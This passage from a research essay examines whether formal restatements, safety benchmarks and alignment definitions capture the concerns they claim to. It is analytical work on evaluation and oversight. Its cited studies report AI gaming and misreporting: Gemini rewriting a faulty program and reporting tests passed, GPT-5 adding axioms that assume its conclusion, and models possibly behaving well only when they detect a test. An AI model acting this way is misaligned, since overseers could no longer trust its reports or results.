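Anyone can check this with pencil and paper, so mathematicians didn't have to trust Fable. In May an internal OpenAI model also found a counterexample to a conjecture about unit distances that Paul Erdős made in 1946 (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026). *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists AI-assisted disproofs of two other conjectures, from 1979 and 1981.

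Easy checking also helps the search, because a model can propose thousands of functions and let software discard the failures. A search for separating examples has to check each case twice, once against the restatement and once against the concern. Software can often do the first check, but the second takes judgement, and a model will sometimes get it wrong. Suppose a model generates 1,000 cases that satisfy a faithful restatement and wrongly decides that 1% of them fail the concern. It will report ten false separating examples. A person can still review ten cases, and one real example would be enough to show that a restatement is unfaithful. Finding none is much weaker evidence that the restatement is faithful, since the model may never have tried the right kind of case.

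Progress on counterexamples should therefore make it much easier to produce unexpected examples that satisfy a restatement, but it is weaker evidence about whether models can recognise which of them matter.

### Cases in both directions

Some separating examples satisfy the restatement but not the concern. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof is arguably one. The official prize problem offers four alternatives, and *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of research problems in Lean, notes that OpenAI established two of them. Both allow an external force on the fluid, and *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) says the result covers only this forced version. Someone who wanted to know whether a fluid can break down without an external force still has no answer. But the prize's wording allows the force, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the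 proof leaves anything out.

Other separating examples meet the concern but fail the restatement. The Formal Conjectures collection once defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one in which the coefficient of every power of x is odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients above its degree are zero, which is even. So every polynomial failed the definition, including 1 + x + x².

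A restatement that is too strict can make people overlook good solutions. For example, the first definition of the alignment problem would exclude a machine that doesn't share a person's preferences but reliably follows instructions and lets people switch it off, even though many would regard such a machine as a success.

If the original statement is true, a counterexample to its formal version is also a separating example. The truth of a textbook theorem is easy to establish. When the original is an open problem, a counterexample might disprove it or might only expose an error in the formalization, and someone has to check which.

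### Testing a statement by its consequences

In their 2026 workshop paper, Mohammad and Sheikh describe a procedure for finding separating examples. A model reads the original English and writes *probes*, which are statements that should or should not follow from it. The procedure translates the probes into Lean, and an automatic prover spends up to 30 seconds testing whether the formal version implies each one. A result that differs from the prediction suggests that the formal version doesn't mean the same thing as the English.

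One of their examples starts from the theorem that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there (roughly, there is a limit to how abruptly it can change). The formal version left out "closed". A probe applied the formal version to 1/x on the interval from 0 to 1 without its endpoints, where the function gets steeper without limit as x approaches 0. Unlike the original theorem, the formal version falsely implies that 1/x is uniformly continuous on this interval.

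The procedure targets its probes by making mechanical changes to the original, such as dropping a condition or swapping two quantifiers. It then asks the model for statements that follow from one version but not the other. It does this for four classes of error, which Mohammad and Sheikh call drift, including changed quantifiers, missing conditions and wrong types of object. The four classes covered 94% of the errors that people labelled in a pilot study of 400 translations. The procedure also uses probes that should imply the original, and leaving these out lowered its F1 score from 0.91 to 0.80.

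The probes detected 89.6% of the errors on DriftBench at a 3.0% false-alarm rate, while the direct judge detected 63.3%. The probes found 94% of the changed quantifiers and 93% of the missing conditions, but only 66% of the wrong types. The procedure cost 13 times as much as the direct judge. A version that chose its probes adaptively cost four times as much as the judge and detected almost as many errors as the full procedure.

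This comparison favours the probes, because fixed rules introduced the errors in DriftBench and the procedure uses the same kind of rule to decide what to look for. A fairer test used a separate set of 384 translations in which a model had made its own mistakes. There, the probes agreed with experts much more closely than the direct judge did, scoring 0.77 against 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts agreed with each other at 0.81. The paper does contain some slips. For example, its abstract gives the detection rate of Lean's type checker as 41.2%, but that figure belongs to a different baseline, and the type checker detected 11.4%.

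Another, more revealing slip is in an example Mohammad and Sheikh use to warn that probes can't detect a mere change of convention. A homomorphism is a map that respects an operation such as addition, and the theorem in their example says that a homomorphism between groups is injective if it sends only the identity to the identity. The formal version replaced groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses. According to the paper, every probe gave the same result for both versions. But the monoid version is false. One counterexample is the map from the whole numbers under addition to {0, 1} under "take the larger" that sends 0 to 0 and every positive number to 1. It is a homomorphism and sends only 0 to 0, but it isn't injective, because it sends both 1 and 2 to 1. The probes missed this short counterexample, and the paper then classified the error as one that no probe could reveal.

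The procedure also has a problem that stronger models would make worse. Mohammad and Sheikh define a formal version as faithful if it is provably equivalent to a version that competent mathematicians would accept. But any two proved theorems are equivalent, because each can be proved without assuming the other. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. The trivial version of the theorem about maximums, with its quantifiers reversed, therefore counts as faithful. Probes can expose it only because a prover with 30 seconds can't prove everything from scratch. A perfect prover would find that every true statement implies every other, so the probes would no longer detect a true statement about the wrong thing. In the tests by Che and colleagues, most of the unfaithful statements that automatic checks missed were of this kind.

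Definitions don't have this weakness, because two definitions of "polynomial with odd coefficients" can classify 1 + x + x² differently no matter how strong the prover is. Many alignment restatements depend on definitions, so a critic could test them by asking which particular systems count as honest or obedient.

### How many probes are enough?

Mohammad and Sheikh also prove a bound on the number of probes. Let α be the probability that a random probe reveals a given error. If the probes are independent, the probability that all k of them miss it is

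(1 − α)^k ≤ e^(−αk).

The probability of missing an error is at most δ whenever the number of probes k is at least (1/α) log(1/δ). For wrong types, the hardest class, the estimated α is 0.31. So 15 probes are enough to detect such an error with 99% probability (δ = 0.01), since 4.605/0.31 ≈ 14.9.

The bound assumes that the prover settles every probe. In fact, it fails on about 7% of the probes it ought to settle, so the paper lowers the guaranteed probability of detection from 1 − δ to

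1 − δ − kη,

where η = 0.07. With the paper's standard 32 probes, this is 1 − 0.01 − 2.24 = −1.25, which guarantees nothing. Even with 15 probes, it is −0.06.

The correction is too pessimistic because it requires the prover to succeed on every probe, when one success that reveals the error is enough. Assuming, as in the paper, that the prover's failures are independent, each probe reveals the error with probability 0.31 × 0.93 ≈ 0.29. Sixteen probes restore the 99% guarantee, so an imperfect prover requires only one extra probe.

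The measured results are much worse than that. The 32 probes are divided among the four classes, so only about eight of them look for wrong types. Eight should still detect about 90% of these errors, but the procedure found 66%. One possible explanation is that 0.31 is an average over errors that differ greatly in how easily a probe reveals them. Suppose that a third of the errors escape every probe, and that each probe has a 47% chance of revealing any of the others. The average is still 0.31, but detection will never rise above two thirds, however many probes are used. A critic that kept generating familiar kinds of cases against an alignment restatement would have the same problem, because α is zero for any kind of omission the critic never considers.

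### Solutions that come too easily

A solver can expose a bad restatement just by solving it. If it finds a two-line solution to a famous open problem, there is a good chance that someone has misstated the problem.

The Formal Conjectures collection has 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open problems. As a check on the statements, Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof and similar systems regularly try to prove or disprove them, and people inspect the results. *Formal Conjectures* reports that this mainly reveals misstated problems. Contributors have fixed 291 misstatements so far, some found by provers and others by human reviewers or models that compared the Lean version with its source. Of these, 252 were translation errors, 23 came from conventions that the source had left unstated, and 16 came from mistakes in the source. For alignment concerns, unstated conventions would probably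 account for a much larger share.

AlphaProof helped expose one of the mistakes in the sources, in Erdős Problem 918. The problem asks for a huge infinite graph in which every subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices needs exactly ℵ₀ colours if neighbouring vertices are to have different colours. Here ℵ₀ is the smallest infinite size and ℵ₁ is the next one up. No such graph exists. If ℵ₀ colours are enough for ℵ₁ vertices, then ℵ₁ of those vertices must share a colour. Those vertices have no edges between them, so on their own they need only one colour. An earlier paper by Erdős and Hajnal had asked for at most ℵ₀ colours, which avoids this contradiction. The two versions differ by a single symbol, and people noticed the difference only after AlphaProof and commenters on the Erdős Problems website had found trivial solutions.

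Sometimes the easy solution depends on an extra assumption. Vaught's conjecture is that the number of countable models of a logical theory is either countable or as large as the set of real numbers. The continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute, is that no size lies between those two. Anyone who assumes it can prove the conjecture immediately, without learning anything about logical theories. A review for *OpenFrontiers* (2026), another collection of open problems, rejected this form of the conjecture for that reason.

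Erdős Problem 728 concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, and asks how large the gap a + b − n can be. The first Lean version followed the wording on the website and had an easy solution. It asked whether, for all positive constants ε and C, some a and b greater than εn have a gap greater than C log n. When ε is less than 1, a = b = n works. Both a!b! and n!(a + b − n)! then equal n! × n!, so the first divides the second, and the gap is n, which exceeds C log n once n is large.

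On 4 January 2026, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one reading of the problem, but nobody was sure Erdős had meant that reading. The website's contributors agreed on the version they thought he had intended and decided the proof was only a partial result. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to their version. Its answer was yes, and by 6 January Aristotle had produced a formal proof. The new theorem requires a and b to lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, which rules out a = b = n. For any constants C₁ < C₂, it gives infinitely many examples with a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n.

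The models took about two days to prove the intended version, but people had decided which version was intended, and their decision was only a consensus about what Erdős probably meant. Terence Tao then noticed that the argument allows much larger gaps than the theorem claims, so anyone who took the question "how large?" literally would still want a better answer.

Models sometimes find this kind of fault themselves. In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke include the correction of a misprint in Erdős Problem 1041 among their results.

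When a prover easily solves an open problem, that is weaker evidence of a slip in the formal statement than it used to be. Suppose 5 of 100 open problems contain a slip that makes them easy, and a prover solves all five. If it can't solve any of the others, every solution exposes a slip, but if it can also solve 15 of them, only a quarter of its solutions do. Provers have moved a long way toward the second case. *Formal Conjectures* reports that since the maintainers first froze a set of 100 open problems, they have reclassified 17 as solved, three of them because the answer was already in the literature.

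Someone therefore has to read the solutions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems marked as open. People graded 200 of its solutions and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But the project counted only 13 problems as addressed, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), and for eight of these Aletheia had found an existing solution. So most of the technically correct solutions did not settle the problem people cared about. Joseph Myers, writing in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), thought that having models formalise their own work could help separate the 63 from the 137, but would help much less in deciding whether the solutions had proved anything interesting.

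### When the solver also writes the problem

A model that translates a problem before solving it can make the problem easier in the translation. The LessWrong post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes asking an early version of Gemini to write tests for a sorting program with a deliberate fault. Gemini fixed the fault while rewriting the program, ran the tests on its own version and reported that they had passed. The usual protection is to run both versions on the same inputs. Any input that gives different outputs is a separating example, and finding one takes no judgement because both versions are programs, whereas a concern in ordinary language can't be run.

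Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for gaming in 303 logic problems, where the task is to decide whether a conclusion follows from premises written in English. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to translate the premises into Lean axioms and then prove or refute the conclusion. Kim and colleagues define gaming as an unfaithful translation that allows a proof that a faithful one would not, whether or not the model intended it.

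In some conditions, the researchers asked each model to prove a conclusion true and, in a separate run, to prove it false. If both proofs succeed, either the premises contradict each other or at least one translation is unfaithful. Both proofs succeeded for 7 to 11 of the 203 problems from a dataset called FOLIO, depending on the model and the prompt. But eight of the FOLIO problems were themselves faulty, seven of them because their premises were contradictory. Without those eight, at most four cases remained. Both proofs also succeeded for 3 to 11 of the other 100 problems, partly because of ambiguous questions and partly unfaithful translations.

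Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming when models did everything in one pass, even after a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. The models usually reported failure instead.

Kim and colleagues found more when they divided the work into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms and then had to prove the conclusion without changing them. GPT-5 added axioms of its own in 107 of 909 attempts. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers classified, it assumed the conclusion. This is easy to catch by comparing the two stages.

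DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its axioms in the second stage, but some of its translations were wrong from the start. One premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek translated both into the same Lean statement, so the proof was trivial. Tokyo has hosted the summer Olympics twice, so a country could have won the most medals there without doing so at the last Games. This possibility shows that the translation doesn't match the premise, but Claude Opus 4.5, which Kim and colleagues used as a judge, didn't notice the problem. Checking the final answer would not have caught it either, because the answer was correct.

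GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are now old models, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the DeepSeek case would be hard to catch with any model, because nothing in the Lean code looked wrong. An alignment researcher who asks one model both to formalise a concern and to prove a theorem about it faces the same difficulty. One commenter on the LessWrong post writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any errors in them are at least accidental.

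### Searching for cases in alignment

None of these studies asked a model to find a separating example for an alignment concern, but the mind-uploading definition shows what the task would involve. A critic could list ways to satisfy the definition, such as programming a person's preferences directly, training the machine, or copying a brain. A current model might well think of copying a brain. To recognize that as a spurious solution, the critic would also have to know that the concern is about machines that learn.

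Mohammad and Sheikh's method would probably work on the revised definition. Dropping the condition about learning gives something close to the first definition, and an upload satisfies this looser version but not the revised one. But the researcher had to find the upload before the revised definition existed, and a method that drops conditions from a text can't find a condition that nobody has written down.

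The Alignment Research Center's first draft was an easier case, because a program that only sampled a few inputs satisfied it, and such a program clearly explains nothing.

The revised definition also has doubtful cases. It requires the machine to learn a person's preferences quickly and without damaging them. A machine could learn them in a day by running harmful experiments on other people. It would then share the person's preferences, which wouldn't have changed, so it would seem to satisfy the definition. Many people would say it hadn't solved the problem they were worried about. The researcher could reply that the person would have objected to the experiments, so the machine did damage the preferences by acting against them. "Damaging" could mean either changing a preference or violating it, and the definition doesn't specify which.

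## Can models tell whether a safety benchmark measures what it claims?

A benchmark restates a concern as hundreds of questions and a scoring rule, so one bad question doesn't discredit it the way one separating example can show that a definition is unfaithful. The questions as a whole may cover the wrong things, or the score may reward the wrong behavior. Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of personality, which nobody can observe directly, and developed several ways to check a test's construct validity, meaning whether it measures what it claims to.

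### Checking a test of honesty

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model is honest, meaning that it doesn't assert things it believes to be false. The developer uses TruthfulQA, a benchmark that scores whether a model's answers to factual questions are true.

*Content validity* is how fully a benchmark's questions cover the important parts of the property it claims to measure. A model might answer a plain question honestly but lie when a user pressures it, when instructed to deceive someone, or when reporting on its own work. Factual questions cover little of this behavior.

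*Convergent validity* requires a benchmark's scores to agree with other measures of the same property, so models that do well on TruthfulQA should also do well on other honesty tests. *Discriminant validity* requires the scores to be distinct from measures of different properties. TruthfulQA has a serious problem with discriminant validity because a true answer requires knowledge as well as honesty. Suppose one model can answer 90% of the questions correctly but lies on a tenth of those, while another can answer 75% correctly and never lies. If both get every other question wrong, the dishonest model scores 81% and the honest one 75%.

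*Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts behaviour outside the benchmark, such as whether a model admits that the program it wrote failed its tests. A benchmark can fail all these checks and still be repeatable. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, it may give the same score every time while leaving out the same part of the property.

### What human reviewers found

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a human baseline. In it, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks. The team used keywords and GPT-4o mini to filter 46,114 papers from six major conferences, and the experts then selected from the remaining papers and assessed those they chose.

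Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often used contested definitions, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Some compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject (35.2%) or with a more realistic setting (31.2%). Of the benchmarks, 12.3% took all their questions from whatever datasets were readily available, and another 27.0% took some of their questions that way. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

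Two experts reviewed each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that is about 76% agreement. So a model that disagreed with an expert on a quarter of such questions might do as well as a second expert. But the experts mostly recorded whether the authors had followed good practice, which doesn't guarantee that a benchmark measures the right thing. The review also doesn't show how often experts overlook an omission.

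Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks for *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only for risks that their designers had specified in advance. Only 34% come with a statement of their blind spots. For the rest, a critic would have to work out from the questions what is missing.

The same review shows why a refusal rate can be a poor guide to harm outside the test. It multiplies the share of harmful requests a model fails to refuse by how common those requests are among real users. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, so its failure rate was about seven times higher for sexual content. Requests for sexual content are also about 120 times as common, which makes the estimated exposure roughly 800 times higher. The published table gives a much smaller difference because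 its results for sexual content and violence fit only if the prevalences of the two categories are swapped. A model could find this error by multiplying the failure rate for either category by its prevalence and comparing the result with the table.

### Patterns in the scores

Statistical audits can test whether benchmarks agree with each other, and they don't require anyone to read the questions. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that ranked the models reliably. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each claims to measure, then checked whether those in the same group ranked the models similarly.

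Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, generally agreed with each other, but they agreed about as well with benchmarks of other capabilities. Safety benchmarks were much less consistent. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlation between two benchmarks of the same concept was often close to zero or negative.

In a regression that included both factors, sharing a scoring format (multiple choice, exact match or a model as judge) predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. Two honesty benchmarks could therefore agree mainly because both use a model as judge and the judge gives higher scores to the same style of answer.

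The study also identified benchmarks that may be mislabeled. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes Maria and John going to the gym and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report when they release a commercial model.

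The study has no honesty category. Desai and colleagues put TruthfulQA under "knowledge", following an earlier classification. That seems fair given what the benchmark rewards, but it means the study can't show whether honesty benchmarks agree with one another.

Correlations also can't show why benchmarks disagree. Doctors assess newborns with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs that need not go together. Honesty may be similar. A model could resist pressure from users but lie when instructed to, so two good honesty tests might disagree because they cover different parts of the concept. Misleading agreement is more worrying for anyone looking for omissions. If every honesty benchmark left out what models claim about their own work, the benchmarks could still agree perfectly, and no correlation would reveal the gap.

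The study also does not adjust for general ability. If newer models are both more honest and more knowledgeable, a valid honesty test will rank models in much the same order as a knowledge test.

### Is "harmful refusal" one thing?

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined whether the HELM Safety leaderboard measures one underlying tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of its datasets might do so, but models passed 92% to 94% of the items in three of them, which left too little variation to analyse. The researchers therefore analysed 81 models' answers to 398 items from the fourth, HarmBench, which had a pass rate of 67%.

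They used item response theory, which psychologists developed to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form here, the probability that a model passes an item is

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates models, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. If HarmBench measures one tendency, a single θ for each model should be enough to predict which items it passes.

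The researchers hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. With a single θ, the predicted probability of the actual result averaged 63% (geometric mean). With a separate θ for each of direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, the average rose to 77%. A more flexible formula with a single θ reached 72%, so much of the improvement came from the choice of formula. The version with three θs still predicted better, with fewer parameters than the flexible formula.

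Two models can get nearly the same HarmBench score while failing on different kinds of requests. The benchmark has 199 direct requests, 99 requests embedded in context and 100 about copyright. A model that fails only the copyright items scores 74.9%, while one that fails only the embedded requests scores 75.1%. The second model looks slightly safer, even though it would help with any harmful request that came with enough context.

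Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated tendency to refuse. On a handful of items, one company's models passed more often than the other's. Most of these differences disappeared once they matched models within each type of request, which suggests that the single score for refusal mixed different behaviours. With only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, they couldn't rule out real differences between the developers.

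Such a test can show that one score combines several properties, but it can't identify them. A benchmark could also pass the test and still measure the wrong property. For example, if one θ predicted every answer on an honesty benchmark, that θ might still represent knowledge rather than honesty.

### Models as auditors

Statistical audits need results from many models, and Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 GPU-hours to collect theirs. A language model can read a benchmark's questions and documentation before anyone runs the benchmark.

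*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a system that gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software environment, and asks it to find contradictions between them. In one task, the instructions asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a chemical notation, but the scoring script searched for ordinary drug names, so an answer that followed the instructions would fail. Several rounds of human review had missed this.

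The best evidence of accuracy comes from 50 bioinformatics tasks that experts had reviewed independently. The experts' revisions contained 24 issues, and five models together identified 20 of them exactly (83.3%) for under $15. BenchGuard also reported issues that weren't on the experts' list, but the automatic matching didn't establish whether these were real, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. On another benchmark, the original authors confirmed 12 defects that BenchGuard had found. This shows that it finds real faults, but not how many it missed, because the list included only defects it had reported.

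BenchGuard checks whether the parts of a task fit together. If an honesty benchmark had a wrong answer in its key, a system like this could probably find it. But if none of the questions pressured the model to lie, the instructions, answers and scoring script could still all be consistent, leaving nothing to flag. Tu and colleagues also exclude open-ended conversations, where much dishonesty would appear.

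Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) come closer to checking coverage with *BenchBrowser*, a search tool for more than 20 collections of benchmarks. A user describes a skill in plain language, a model rewrites the description as sample questions, and the tool finds similar questions in the benchmarks. A search for Go programming, for example, returns far fewer questions than one for Python, so a high "programming" score may mostly reflect skill in Python. A developer could search for "admitting a mistake in its own work" and see whether any honesty benchmark tests it.

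An automatic judge rated 89% of the top 20 results as at least partly relevant for broad topics, but only 56% for specific applications such as studying for an exam. Relevance is also the easier half of the problem. To conclude that a benchmark leaves something out, the user needs to know that the search would have found it, and the tool found only 42% of the questions it should have in a test on broad topics. (This is probably an underestimate, because the test counted questions from closely related topics as wrong.)

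The user also has to think of the missing part before searching for it. Neither study measured how often a model can read a benchmark and correctly name an untested part of the concept, as a critic of an alignment benchmark would have to do.

### How an audit can go wrong

Another way to test a benchmark is to edit its questions and see whether the scores respond as they should. For example, a model's answer to a TruthfulQA question should change if the edit changes which answer is true, but not if it only changes the layout. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran this kind of audit on five safety benchmarks and two small models. *Auditing the Audit* describes five classes of faults in that audit, none of which was visible in the final numbers.

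- Some edits never reached the model. The program changed the labels on TruthfulQA's answers in a part of the data that the new scorer didn't read, so every one of these edits left the question unchanged.
- A program that extracted answers from the model's text could read only 44% of one model's TruthfulQA answers and marked the rest wrong. However truthful the model was, it couldn't score above 44%.
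- Some scoring rules did not match the benchmark's intentions. One version of TruthfulQA always lists the correct answers first, which rewards a scorer that favours early options.
- An error in the statistics treated the original and edited versions of each question as unrelated, which made the results look less certain than they were.
- The audit's measure suited some benchmarks and not others. It rewards answers that change when the key content changes. That is right for TruthfulQA, but a fair model's answers on BBQ should stay the same when the social group changes.

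The audit's main measure divides the effect of changing the content by the effect of changing the form, with a minimum of 0.01 in the denominator. If the effects are 0.2 and 0.1, the ratio is 2. If a bug then stops the form edits from having any effect, the ratio rises to 20, and the benchmark looks ten times more sensitive to what it is supposed to measure. Li and colleagues introduced such a bug while fixing an earlier one, and found it only by inspecting the raw probabilities.

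They propose six checks that an audit should pass before anyone relies on it. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six, but this is not evidence against the benchmarks, because two of the checks were only proposals and no combination could have passed them.

A model that reads code well should catch some of these faults, such as edits that never reach the scorer. The mismatch with BBQ is harder to catch because the code may work as written, and a critic would have to know what a fair model should do.

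### Raising safety scores automatically

Weak benchmarks do more damage when models optimise them directly. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported on automated alignment researchers, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that invent training methods and test them on small open models. For each of ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks, five agents spent up to 48 hours trying to raise scores on three to five benchmarks.

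The measure of progress on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The agents raised this score for all ten failures. Their best method for reducing deception closed 82% of the gap on tests from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether pressure will make a model contradict what it believes.

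To check whether the improvements were real, the researchers then tested the top method for each failure on a benchmark the agents had never seen. It beat the untrained model in all ten cases. They also applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. Finally, they used Petri, a tool in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 invents a scenario, talks to the model for up to five turns and grades its worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length. Petri was not used to choose these methods, so this is good evidence that the agents changed the models' behaviour beyond the benchmarks.

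For deception, though, the improvement was much smaller in conversation. The untrained model scored 7.5 on Petri and the winning method scored about 5.7, which is 28% of the way to a perfect 1. Petri grades the worst moment of each conversation, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the benchmark's. But a method from the middle of the agents' leaderboard did just as well on Petri, at 5.4, so the agents' progress from the middle of the leaderboard to the top had no measurable effect on deception in conversation. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may have had nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or that such small models couldn't become much safer. They tested only four methods for each of two failures, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

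In another experiment, three teams of agents each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark. Every team raised its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks it hadn't seen was close to zero. This is stronger evidence of poor convergent validity than a correlation, because the researchers changed the models' scores on one benchmark and measured the effect on the others. Some methods just taught the model to refuse more, and the highest-scoring of these often failed a separate check on harmless requests.

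*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, the version on Anthropic's website) describes the work as relatively safe to automate because fixes are judged by an objective benchmark rather than a fallible human. But people chose the benchmarks, and they admitted each one after inspecting about 25 questions and 25 responses to check, among other things, that it elicited the intended behaviour.

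The paper acknowledges that all these evaluations, including Petri, are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use. They also share a definition of deception, which for the agents meant stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false. The researchers excluded models that lie because they are instructed to, arguing that this is a different mechanism and that a fix for one may not work for the other. The unseen benchmark and the Petri conversations had to test the same mechanism as the original benchmarks. That is a fair way to test whether a fix generalises, but it can't reveal that the definition leaves out part of what people mean by honesty.

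In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, on all ten failures at once. This training closed 65% of the gap on Petri with about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This time Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

The researchers rejected any method that made the model show more awareness of being tested, since such a model might behave well only during the audit. They describe this check for related runs, in which the judge looked for signs of awareness in the conversation, so a model that recognised the test without mentioning it would have passed.

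## How much of the original concern must the critic be shown?

Chen and colleagues defined deception in a way that leaves out lying on instruction. A critic that read only their definition and their benchmarks would find that they match, because neither mentions such lies. The critic would notice the omission only if it knew what people meant by honesty before anyone defined it.

An alignment concern can be hard to collect in full, because the people who hold it may have spread it across essays and replies to comments and left some of their assumptions unwritten. The restatement often comes with a one-paragraph summary of the concern, and the same person usually wrote both.

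### How a summary can hide an omission

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, ask how to build a powerful AI system that cooperates when its programmers try to correct it. They call such a system corrigible and list four requirements:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers.
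- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

They then turn to a simpler problem about an agent with a shutdown button. They look for a utility function (a formula for scoring outcomes, which the agent tries to maximise) that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
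3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds new agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

Soares and colleagues describe this as a small part of the corrigibility problem. But *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) defines corrigibility by paraphrasing the five conditions, then presents a "complete formal solution" for a game about an off switch. A critic that took this definition as the original concern would compare the five conditions with a paraphrase of them and find nothing missing, because neither mentions altering the system or repairing a broken button.

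Nayebi's design goes beyond the definition by also rewarding the agent for telling the truth. A critic that knew only the definition couldn't judge whether this is enough. The agent gets the full reward if every sentence it utters is true, so it can say nothing or mislead with true sentences. The original requirement rules out manipulation as well as lying. Nayebi also adds a penalty to discourage the agent from getting people to change its values. The penalty protects against tampering, but it also seems to discourage the agent from reporting a fault in its own values so that programmers could fix it. Under the first of the original requirements, the agent should preferably give this kind of help.

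### What judges do when they see less

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) used seven public datasets to measure the effect of withholding context from a judge. The same judge received the same instructions with and without the material that a text had to respect. This material was the article for a news summary, the original sentence for a translation, and the retrieved passages for an answer based on them.

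In one case, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that its sources didn't include this information. Without seeing the source passages, the judge found nothing wrong with this cautious answer in three attempts. When it was also shown the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

Three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were tested on 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. Their balanced accuracies were 56.5% to 58.7% without the documents and 77.5% to 79.5% with them. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but it did worse without the documents than the cheapest did with them. A stronger model might already know more of the background. A current model may well have learned all four requirements for corrigibility in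 training, but it can't have learned about a concern that someone raised in a comment thread last week.

Withholding context sometimes caused false alarms rather than misses. On news summaries, the judge without the article caught 93% of the sentences with errors, but it also flagged 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it caught 84% and flagged only 31% of the correct ones. A critic that doesn't know the original concern could similarly seem good at catching omissions because it objects to nearly every restatement.

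Of the tests by Kumar and colleagues, the one most like showing a critic only an author's summary used requests with constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit. Another model rewrote each request to remove these constraints, and the judge saw only the rewritten request and the response. The system that had written the response then revised it to address the judge's comments. Over 300 responses, the revisions satisfied 28 constraints that the originals had missed but broke 66 that the originals had met, which lowered the share of constraints satisfied by 8 percentage points. Two repeats gave similar results. When the system was told to revise without any comments, the share rose by about 6 points. On arithmetic problems, however, revising without comments did more harm than following a judge that hadn't been shown the problem. A researcher who revised a restatement to satisfy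 a critic that had seen only the summary could lose parts of the concern in the same way.

### How much is enough?

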